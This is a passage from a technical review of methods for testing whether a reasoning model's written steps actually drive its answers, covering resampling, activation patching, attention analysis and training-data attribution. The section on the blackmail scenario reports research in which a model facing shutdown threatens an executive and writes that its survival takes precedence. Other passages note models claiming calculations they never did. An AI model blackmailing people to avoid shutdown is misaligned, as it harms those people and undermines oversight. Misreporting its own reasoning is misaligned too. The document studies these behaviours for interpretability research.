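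The fourth stage uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If P(a) is the share of rollouts ending in answer *a* when the model replaces S, and Q(a) is the share when it keeps S, the counterfactual importance of S is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln[ P(a) / Q(a) ],

where the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose the chatbot answers "not safe" in 50 per cent of rollouts without a certain step and 90 per cent with it, and otherwise answers "safe". The score is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A step that made no difference would score 0. A step that lowered the share from 50 to 10 per cent would also score 0.51, because KL divergence measures the size of a change and not its direction.

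Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on ten competition maths problems. They used 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each problem, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that set out a plan or questioned earlier work, including by backtracking, had the highest importance, while calculations and recalled facts had less. The pattern was similar in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

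Noise is unlikely to explain this result. Random variation tends to raise KL scores, especially when few replacements pass the filter. Fewer passed for calculations than for plans, so noise should have raised the scores for calculations more. The choice of problems is a more important limitation. The researchers chose problems the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, where each sentence could more easily change the outcome, so the results don't show how often a single sentence matters on easier questions.

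When Bogdan and colleagues used Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test instead, calculations had the largest effect. A plan determines what the model will calculate later, but it can't help a model that has to answer before doing the calculation.

In one problem that shows the difference, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model reached 20 in its eighth sentence, and the share of rollouts with the correct answer kept falling up to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. It then calculated 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits. Early answering missed the importance of sentence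 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion.

Bogdan and colleagues print five of the model's replacements for sentence 13. The two that led to the correct answer also proposed converting the number. One of the three that led to a wrong answer pointed out that 6 is 0110 in binary, the fact that explains the mistake. Each replacement comes from a single rollout, so this may be chance, but stating a relevant fact doesn't help unless the model goes on to use it.

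Sentence 13 is also a proposal, so it can't be true or false. The same goes for most of the plans and doubts that scored highest. For someone looking for a false premise, a high score marks a sentence that set the direction of the reasoning, and the claims worth checking are probably in the sentences that follow.

Resampling doesn't solve overdetermination, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. If the chatbot starts from the label and a tester resamples that step, the chatbot may start from the leaflet instead and still answer "not safe". The step about the label then scores about zero, just as it would if the tester had deleted it.

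### Resilience and the blackmail scenario

The filter checks only the sentence that replaces S, but the model can make the same point later. If a tester removes "the label warns against grapefruit juice", the model might write "let me look at the passages" and then quote the label.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how hard it is to keep a sentence's content out of the reasoning. They resample from that sentence onward and find the new sentence closest to the original. If the two are similar enough, they resample again from the new sentence, repeating until nothing similar appears. A sentence's resilience is the number of times its content comes back.

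They also define a stricter importance score, counterfactual++, which uses the same formula except that P includes only the rollouts in which nothing similar to S appears at any later point.

Macar and colleagues used both measures to study a scenario designed by researchers at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. According to the emails, an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to wipe Alex and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. To find out which parts of the reasoning led to the threat, Macar and colleagues took 20 blackmail traces from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence.

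Many of the traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any type, returning only about one to four times, and their importance on the stricter score was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail scored higher. On the original score, all types had looked about equally important. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences were probably rationalisations and did not drive the decision.

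If blackmail and its absence were equally likely, a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 would correspond to a change of only about 2 to 4 percentage points. That is smaller than the divergence expected from noise between two groups of 100 rollouts with the same underlying fifty-fifty odds, which would average about 0.01. The scores may be this low because the researchers pooled many rollouts, or because most of the rollouts ended the same way. In the second case, the low scores would be weaker evidence, because no sentence could have made much difference.

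The higher score for planning comes partly from the method. The stricter score counts only rollouts in which the model never returns to a similar plan, and a model that never plans to blackmail anyone will rarely do it. Those rollouts would show less blackmail regardless of why the model dropped the plan. A fair comparison would have to keep the plan out without selecting rollouts by what the model wrote later.

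The self-preservation finding is more convincing because the same selection did not produce a large effect there. Inserting self-preservation sentences into traces also changed the blackmail rate very little. But this is evidence only about the written sentences. The emails still say that Alex will be wiped at five o'clock, so a model could respond to the threat without writing it down. Testing whether the threat itself is load-bearing would require removing it from the emails. Macar and colleagues describe theirs as a null finding and note that a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes.

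### On-policy and handwritten edits

Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of an edit matters. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider into traces from the blackmail scenario and a similar whistleblowing scenario. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many continuations at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. They compared these with handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in other contexts.

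The three types of off-policy sentences had little effect on the final decision. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences by the same model from other contexts had about as little effect as the handwritten ones, which suggests that a sentence has to fit its context to have much effect and that matching the model's style isn't enough.

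The researchers also looked at the text immediately around each insertion and added a test on maths problems. The table shows how often the model continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
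| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other contexts | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |

In the two decision scenarios, the model was least likely to ignore on-policy sentences. In maths, it was most likely to ignore on-policy sentences and least likely to ignore handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. If so, handwritten mistakes are a reasonable way to test arithmetic, as in Jia and Mu's experiments, but when a model is deciding what to do, they can make its reasoning look less important than it is.

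Even in the blackmail scenario, the local differences were smaller than they appear in the table. The model changed its plan after 67.4 per cent of on-policy sentences and 64.7 per cent of handwritten ones. Most of the gap in the table comes from cases where the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. The on-policy sentences could also be more specific. For example, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything, while the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular idea in the previous sentence.

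*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) combines resampling with a deliberate error to score each step by its probability of being necessary and sufficient (PNS), the measure Yu and colleagues used. On ten questions, removing low-scoring steps raised the average PNS from 0.41 to 0.88. The researchers see this as evidence of redundancy, but removing the lowest scores from any set raises its average.

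### Importance as advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, replace KL divergence with a simpler measure from reinforcement learning. Let V be the probability that a rollout from just before a step ends in the same answer as the original trace, and let Q be the same probability from just after it. The step's advantage is

A = Q − V.

The researchers estimate each probability from 50 rollouts. In one trace, on a competition geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and checked its work, but this had no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" and found a wrong sign. That step raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent. The two steps look similar, and Du and colleagues found that other language models were poor at identifying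 important steps from the text.

Unlike KL divergence, advantage shows whether a step made the answer more or less likely. It also ignores changes among the other answers. Suppose a step leaves "not safe" at 50 per cent but moves "safe" from 40 to 10 per cent and "ask your doctor" from 10 to 40. The KL divergence is 0.42, nearly as much as in the earlier example, but the advantage for "not safe" is 0.

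The Q of one step is the V of the next, so the advantages of all the steps in a trace add up to the final probability minus the initial one. If the chatbot would answer "not safe" in 94 per cent of rollouts before it has written anything, its steps can add at most 6 percentage points in total. A single step can add more only if other steps lower the probability. This helps explain why Du and colleagues found fewer important steps on easy questions.

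It also means that a step can have no advantage and still be necessary. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tracks the probability of a correct answer in a similar way, gives the example of a long multiplication. If the model can always do the multiplication, doing it doesn't raise the probability, but the model still has to do it to get the answer.

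Rollouts from the starting point contain a full chain of thought, so a high probability of the correct answer there may just mean that the model can be relied on to work it out. Du and colleagues overlook this in one of their conclusions. They compared Qwen3-1.7B with and without its thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning. With the mode on, the share of responses in which the correct answer was more likely than not at every step rose from 24 to 61 per cent. They infer that thinking helps because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

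To find a load-bearing premise, a tester needs to compare the step with its alternatives, and V mixes the two because it includes rollouts in which the model writes the same step again. Du and colleagues prove that the difference between Q and the average result of all other steps is

A / (1 − π),

where π is the probability that the model would write this step anyway. Suppose the chatbot quotes the label 80 per cent of the time and then answers "not safe" with probability 0.9. Otherwise it answers "not safe" with probability 0.4. V is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.80, so the advantage of quoting the label is only 0.10. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.50, the full difference between quoting the label and not quoting it.

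The correction works poorly when π is close to 1. If the chatbot quotes the label 99 per cent of the time, the advantage is 0.005, which is too small to measure, and only about one rollout in a hundred shows what happens when it doesn't. Bogdan and colleagues' score has the same weakness, and they warn that it is unreliable with fewer than about ten differing replacements. If the model always writes the step, resampling provides no comparison, so a tester has to write the alternative, which brings all the problems of off-policy edits.

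Du and colleagues did not test the corrected measure, because it is hard to decide when two steps count as different. Using plain advantage, they found that expressions of doubt were among the steps most likely to matter in correct responses, which agrees with Bogdan and colleagues. But with thinking mode on, calculations also ranked near the top. The difference in measures may explain part of this disagreement, since the corrected measure would give higher scores to steps the model usually writes, but the models and problems also differed.

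The probability of a correct answer often both rises and falls during a trace. It rose steadily, by Bachmann and colleagues' criterion, in only 15 to 45 per cent of correct traces on a set of competition problems, depending on the model. In one trace, the probability fell when Qwen2.5-7B tried an inequality that did not help. It recovered when the model identified a symmetry in the problem, and rose again after arithmetic that looks no harder than the earlier steps.

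In some traces the probability stayed near zero until the end. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long, apparently relevant argument and then gave the correct answer, 80, although it also wrote that its reasoning did not support that answer. None of the steps in that argument was load-bearing, because the model guessed the answer.

### Cost and sampling error

Rollouts that start just after one sentence also start just before the next, so each group can be used to test both sentences. Even so, a 144-sentence trace with 100 rollouts per sentence needs 14,400 continuations. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens. If a typical continuation is half that length, analysing one trace takes about 30 million tokens.

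A hundred rollouts are still not very many. If an answer has probability p and the tester samples n rollouts on each side of a step, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 with 100 rollouts and 0.16 with 20. With 100 rollouts, a difference has to be about 0.14 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Testing 144 sentences at that level would produce about seven false positives if none of them mattered. Filtering out replacements that mean the same as the original increases the standard error, to about 0.17 if only ten remain.

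Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two neighbouring steps with 50 rollouts each can reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more in the probability of the final answer. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per step. They therefore combine rollouts from many steps. The probability usually stays fairly level for a while and then jumps, so an algorithm divides the trace into level stretches and estimates one probability for each. A stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts. The researchers count a step as consequential if they can locate a jump at that exact step and there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the jump exceeds 0.1.

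The method was checked by selecting steps using half of the rollouts and testing them on the other half. Between 97 and 99 per cent of the steps passed again, but only 10 to 36 per cent did when neighbouring points were compared without combining rollouts.

About 2 per cent of steps were consequential for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, and about 0.5 per cent with it on. The true share is probably higher, because the method detected only about half of the jumps of 0.15 in simulations, and the researchers discarded jumps that they couldn't assign to one step. The method can also report a single turning point when the change is gradual, as it did in 81 per cent of simulations of a gradual rise over five steps. The researchers estimate that up to 13 per cent of traces with thinking mode on contain such gradual changes.

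In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured the noise directly by collecting 1.77 billion tokens of rollouts from two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. Quadrupling the number of rollouts roughly halved the error, as the formula predicts. With enough rollouts, most of the apparent fluctuation between neighbouring tokens disappeared, leaving flat stretches separated by a few sharp forks.

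They then used this pattern to reduce computation by averaging over neighbouring points within each flat stretch. When they sampled at every fourth token, averaging made 5 rollouts per point about as accurate as 25, and 30 about as accurate as 100. But it was slightly less accurate than the raw counts at the largest forks. Sampling at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near forks. A load-bearing step is likely to be at a large fork, so these savings are least useful where a tester most needs accuracy. It may be better to scan the trace with little computation and then sample heavily around any apparent jump.

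To study a type of claim rather than one particular trace, a tester can spread the rollouts over many traces. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. For one résumé, sentences saying that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

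Such averages can hide differences between contexts. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified tended to lead to rejection. But for four of the eight résumés, "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the five sentences that most increased the chance of an interview, raising it by 1.0 to 1.3 points.

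## Intervening on activations and attention

Researchers can leave a reasoning step's text unchanged and alter the internal values the model computes from it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recommends this because a model may take several internal routes to an answer while writing out only one. It proposes matching each written step to internal values and testing whether changing those values affects the later steps and the answer. A chain of thought that passes this test could still omit other influences on the answer. The altered values may also be ones that never occur in normal use, so this method doesn't fully avoid the problem of unnatural edits.

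### Activation patching

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B). Part of each update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The values at a particular layer and token are called activations, and the running list for one token is called its residual stream.

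Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what they cause. Suppose the drug label's advice is to stop drinking grapefruit juice three days before the first tablet. A tester could:

1. Run the model on a prompt in which the label has "five" instead of "three", and save the activations at that word.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite the activations at "three" in one layer with the saved ones.
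3. Check whether the answer changes from three days to five.

The size of the effect is

M(patched run) − M(original run),

where M is a score such as the log probability of "five days". A large effect means that information at that layer and position reaches the answer.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that each combination of layer and position needs its own run. For a 200-token prompt and 36 layers, that is 7,200 runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects, so the tester needs to check only the most promising combinations with real patches.

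*Agentic Large Language Models* also states that patching allows "definitive causal claims". That is reasonable for a positive result but not for a null one. If the leaflet also contains "three days", the model may give the same answer after the tester patches the label, just as it may after the tester deletes it.

### A test with a predicted answer

Earlier patching studies of written reasoning mostly measured how much a patch worsened performance. This can show that a step's tokens matter, but not that its content affected the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) therefore uses puzzles designed so that each patch should lead to one particular new answer.

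The puzzles are chains of lookups about invented words. For example, a prompt might state that the teacher of Dax is Wug and the teacher of Wug is Fep, and ask for the teacher of Dax's teacher. The model writes "Wug" as step 1 and "Fep" as step 2, then answers "Fep". In a second version, Dax's teacher is Tob. Both versions also state that the teacher of Tob is Lun. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane copy the activations from where the model writes "Tob" in the second run to where it writes "Wug" in the first. The visible text still contains "Wug", and the model continues from there. The patch succeeds only if the final answer is "Lun".

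They wrote 50 puzzles for each length from two to six lookups, or "hops". Qwen3-4B solved 224 of the 250 in the required format, and they patched each step of those solutions. The table shows how often the answer changed to the predicted one.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Predicted answer |
| --- | --- |
| Patch the stated step (layer 8) | 76.9% |
| Patch the same values into a random position | 11.3% |
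| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Rewrite the step in the text | 88.2% |

Patches made after the model had given its answer never changed it. When the patch came from an unrelated puzzle, the model answered with the word from that puzzle in only 1 to 15 per cent of cases. The stated steps therefore seem to carry specific content into the answer. Patching a step worked about 93 per cent as often as patching the fact behind it (the paper gives 96 per cent, which doesn't match its own figures).

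Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps. When they compared the two tests step by step, 111 steps passed only the text test and 14 passed only the patching test, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. The difference was largest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for two hops compared with 6.6 for six.

But patching may instead understate the dependence. The puzzles use invented words, so the model couldn't have solved them without the facts in the prompt. Yet patching a fact produced the predicted answer only 83 per cent of the time, so the test misses about one real dependence in six. One likely reason is that a patch at layer 8 doesn't change the information that later tokens already received from "Wug" in lower layers, whereas rewriting the word changes every layer. Another is that the patch loses part of a word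 when the two words have different numbers of tokens, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

The result also depends on the layer. Patching succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time at layer 4, where it is closer to swapping the word, and had no effect by layer 20. According to the researchers, the relevant information from the step has already passed to later tokens by then. A tester who patched only the upper layers would wrongly conclude that none of the steps mattered.

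### Longer puzzles and harder questions

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps, with a success rate of 54.8 per cent. Its rate fell from 68 per cent on two-hop puzzles to 30 per cent on six-hop ones, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75 and 79 per cent. This seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that models follow corrupted steps more often on harder tasks.

The two studies differ in task, model and measure, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Jia and Mu compared maths, exam and reasoning questions, mainly using Gemma-2-9B, and counted wrong answers after an error in the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made one kind of puzzle longer and counted only the predicted answer. After a patch to the first of six steps, the model must still get five lookups right. At 90 per cent accuracy per lookup, it would reach the predicted answer only 59 per cent of the time,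 even if it always used the patched step.

Such mistakes probably don't explain the whole drop. The paper reports that at most 19 per cent of patches to a step changed the answer to one other than the predicted answer. If that limit also holds for the smaller model's six-hop puzzles, mistakes account for at most half of the drop, and in the remaining cases the model kept its original answer. It may have gone back to the facts in the prompt instead of using its written step. The six-hop figure is also uncertain, because the smaller model produced only 120 usable solutions across all five lengths.

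### Receiver heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads. A head assigns weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. The reasoning might depend on a sentence that many later sentences draw on heavily.

Bogdan and colleagues used this idea to look for important sentences in the maths traces they resampled. For each head, they averaged the weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but a few concentrated it on particular sentences. The researchers call these receiver heads and identify them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values.

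The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tended to pick out the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. Randomly chosen heads also agreed fairly well, at 0.45. Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and checks, and little to calculations. This matches the resampling results for plans and doubts, but not for checks, which had low importance under resampling.

To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues disabled them. Disabling 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in the model, lowered accuracy from 64 to 28 per cent, while disabling 512 other heads in the same layers lowered it to 37 per cent. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49 and 53 per cent respectively, too close to distinguish. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more useful than others, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to are load-bearing. A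 sentence's score also depends on its position in the trace, which Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge as a confound.

### Attention suppression

Attention suppression is a more direct test. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They kept the trace's text fixed and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token. The average change across a later sentence's tokens shows how strongly that sentence depends on the blocked one.

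Suppression produced a plausible map of how the model corrected itself in the problem about the number of binary digits in 66666. In sentence 12, the model decides to recheck its first answer of 20 digits. In sentences 43 and 44 it finds that 20 conflicts with a new answer of 19, and in sentence 66 it explains that leading zeros don't count. The map showed strong links from sentence 12 to sentences 43 and 66, and from sentence 43 to sentence 65, where the model returns to the conflict.

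Some links between sentences may reflect shared wording rather than reasoning. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the methods from *Thought Anchors* to invented criminal cases in a five-day training project. For simplicity, they deleted sentences instead of blocking attention to them. In a drugs case, an early sentence strongly affected one 16 sentences later, but both contained "The prosecution says" and referred to a legal threshold. A model can predict repeated words by copying them, whether or not it uses the threshold to reach a verdict.

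They also removed facts from the indictment. This mainly affected the sentences that restated those facts, and the restatements stayed in the reasoning, where the model could still use them. To test whether the verdict depended on a fact, they would have had to remove the restatements too, which they didn't have time to do.

### Attribution graphs

A load-bearing premise may not appear in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

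To find out, the researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of how internal signals influence one another and the output for one prompt. Individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so they trained a replacement for part of the model, made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They added terms to correct the replacement's errors and kept the original model's attention patterns. They then removed the weak links from the graph and grouped related features by hand.

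In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that didn't go through Texas. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento".

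As in the lookup puzzles, the change led to a specific predicted answer. This is strong evidence that the model can use an unwritten premise about the state to choose the capital. But it doesn't show that the model needed that premise to answer "Austin", because the shortcut might have been enough. Activating California introduces a competing answer, so the swap tests something different from removing Texas alone. The interventions were also strong, since the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value instead of zero.

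The same approach can check written reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for an intermediate step, computing the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. The method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so failing to find a step is weaker evidence than finding one.

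Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Language models can now do some of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated system found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. It missed two, and the remaining graph had no such features. These questions are well studied and have a known intermediate step, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would find a premise nobody expected.

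### Steps written after the answer is settled

Many models write more reasoning than they seem to need. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: training a probe on the model's activations, stopping the model and making it answer, and having another language model read the text so far. The paper mainly studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B.

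On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods often predicted the answer long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods started out close together and improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the contrast was smaller, at 0.435 and 0.227. This fits the idea that models depend more on written reasoning when the question is hard for them.

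Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which the answer settles. They applied the early-answering test after each sentence. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence *i*, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise,

pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43 to 68 per cent of the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, but after only 13 to 23 per cent for Gemma-4-26B. Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. They studied only traces in which the reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, so the results don't cover questions where the reasoning made little difference.

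They then tested gpt-oss-20b on competition maths by changing numbers on either side of the boundary. With 20 per cent of the numbers changed, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95 per cent when they came after it. With half of the numbers changed, the rates were 27 and 72 per cent.

Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer. Their comparison of earlier and later text isn't quite fair, because when they corrupted the text before the boundary they deleted everything after it, but when they corrupted the text after the boundary they left the earlier text intact. The later reasoning may repeat enough of the solution to preserve the answer when the earlier part is wrong. It also has some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered 28 per cent of the answers.

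Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found further evidence in nine models and seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's activations into probabilities for the next token, and treated a high probability of the correct answer as a sign that the model had settled on it. This sign matched whether the text had stated the answer on only 61.9 per cent of steps. In 58 per cent of the detected mismatches, the probability had barely changed during the step. Replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The 61.9 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because a model that has settled on an answer may still give it a low probability at the end of a sentence if it is about to write something else.

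JeaniceK and colleagues made a model give a verdict after each sentence of its reasoning about a criminal case, and some verdicts changed near the end. A sentence about the quantity of drugs and the paraphernalia moved the model towards "guilty", and the next sentence, about innocent uses for these items, moved it back.

### True-thinking scores

When a model rechecks its answer after settling on it, corrupting the check may have no effect because the original reasoning is enough. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, try to account for this with two tests. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure the change in the probability of the final answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with those steps corrupted too. If N and S are the two changes, the step's true-thinking score is

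½(|N| + |S|).

N is large when the answer needs the step as well as the earlier steps, and S is large when the step can lead to the answer despite errors in the earlier ones. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the reasoning steps of a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen-2.5-7B had an average score of about 0.03. Only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3 per cent above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most steps are "decorative".

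The threshold of 0.7 is too strict for that conclusion. A step that is completely necessary but not sufficient (N = 1, S = 0) scores 0.5, and so does a step that is sufficient but not necessary.

Averaging N and S also hides the difference the two tests were meant to reveal. Suppose the chatbot quotes the drug label in one step and the leaflet in the next. If either warning is enough, the leaflet step has N = 0 and S = 0.85. If the model needs both, it has N = 0.85 and S = 0. The score is 0.425 in both cases, the same as the Shapley value, so it is more useful to report N and S separately.

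The tests also make the model answer immediately after the step, so they can miss the importance of a plan, as early answering can. A low score is stronger evidence that a step is unimportant when the step restates the solution, because the model could use it straight away. About 12 per cent of this model's self-checks and 21 per cent of Nemotron-1.5B's scored below 0.005.

Zhao and colleagues also changed how much a model used a step. They calculated the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the activations of a corrupted step that the model had ignored. On one set of competition problems, this turned 55 per cent of the Qwen-based model's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 4 per cent for a random change of the same size. Subtracting the difference from corrupted steps that had misled the model restored the correct answer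 in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for a random change. These figures are for whichever layer worked best.

Jia and Mu had less success. Probes could predict from Gemma's activations whether it would follow, ignore or correct an error. But in 11,556 attempts, adding the direction found by a probe didn't reliably change what the model did. Adding eight directions together changed its behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the error. The two studies used different models and derived their directions differently, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Jia and Mu's result shows that a direction can predict a model's behaviour without controlling it.

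### Whether the methods agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared their methods on the same 20 traces. The average rank correlation with resampling was only 0.20 for attention suppression and 0.22 for receiver-head scores. The correlation for suppression rose to 0.34 between sentences fewer than five places apart. These figures concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer, so they don't show how often the methods would identify the same load-bearing step.

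Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. Suppression measures a sentence's direct effect on later text while that text is held fixed. Resampling also includes indirect effects, because the model can write something different afterwards. As *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out, a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect if it changes what the model does next. A step can also have a large direct effect but little total effect. If the chatbot quotes the label and then repeats its wording, blocking attention to the quotation will disrupt the repetition, but resampling may give the quotation a score of zero because the model would otherwise have quoted the leaflet.

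*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods for explaining predictions in which median rank correlations were below 0.5. It argues that such disagreement reveals a problem only if the methods measure the same quantity against the same baseline. Closely related methods can agree well. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* used three gradient-based methods to select the core steps of a chain of thought, and all three produced cores of similar size, though not necessarily made up of the same steps. Details can also matter within one kind of analysis. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* cites a finding that a claim about a model's internal circuits was reversed in 73.2 per cent of comparisons between different ways of doing the analysis.

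JeaniceK and colleagues' results on legal reasoning are similarly mixed. In 18 ambiguous cases, the sentences that mattered most under resampling were usually recalled facts, whereas in maths they had been plans and doubts. The attention a sentence received correlated at just 0.23 with its importance under resampling. The researchers also saw very little overlap between the methods' top-ranked sentences. However, they judged this by eye and used a 70-billion-parameter model for resampling and an 8-billion-parameter one for deletion, so the difference may come from the models rather than the methods. A better comparison would run all the methods on one model and include puzzles like Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's, where the tester knows which facts the model must have used.

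## Tracing answers to training documents

When a model answers from memory, its premise came from its training documents. A document is load-bearing if the model would have answered differently without it. The exact test is to remove the document, retrain the model and ask the question again. Testing five million documents individually would take five million training runs, so researchers estimate the results with influence functions, which need only one trained model. The estimates can identify large groups of documents that matter, but they are much less reliable for finding the source of a single fact.

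Even with an unlimited budget, the exact test would be hard to interpret. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) points out that training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, so training twice on the same documents gives two different models. In one of the paper's small experiments, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A tester would therefore have to train several models with the document and several without it, and compare how often each group gives the answer.

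### The influence function

Let θ be the model's weights and ℓₖ(θ) its loss on training document k, which is low when the model predicts the document's text well. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise L, the average loss over all N documents. Now suppose document k counts for slightly less, so that training minimises L − εℓₖ instead, where ε is a small number. At the new minimum, the gradient of L must equal ε times the gradient of ℓₖ. The gradient of L is zero at θ̂ and grows with distance from it at a rate given by the curvature H, a matrix of second derivatives also known as the Hessian. The weights therefore move by about

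ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ̂).

Setting ε to 1/N removes the document completely. If f is the answer's score, such as its log probability, the estimated effect of the removal is

f(without k) − f(with k) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ̂).

The last factor is the direction in which the document's loss rises. The inverse curvature converts this direction into a shift in the weights, which is larger where the training loss is flat. The first gradient converts that shift into a change in the answer's score. If the result is negative, removing the document makes the answer less likely, so the document supports the answer.

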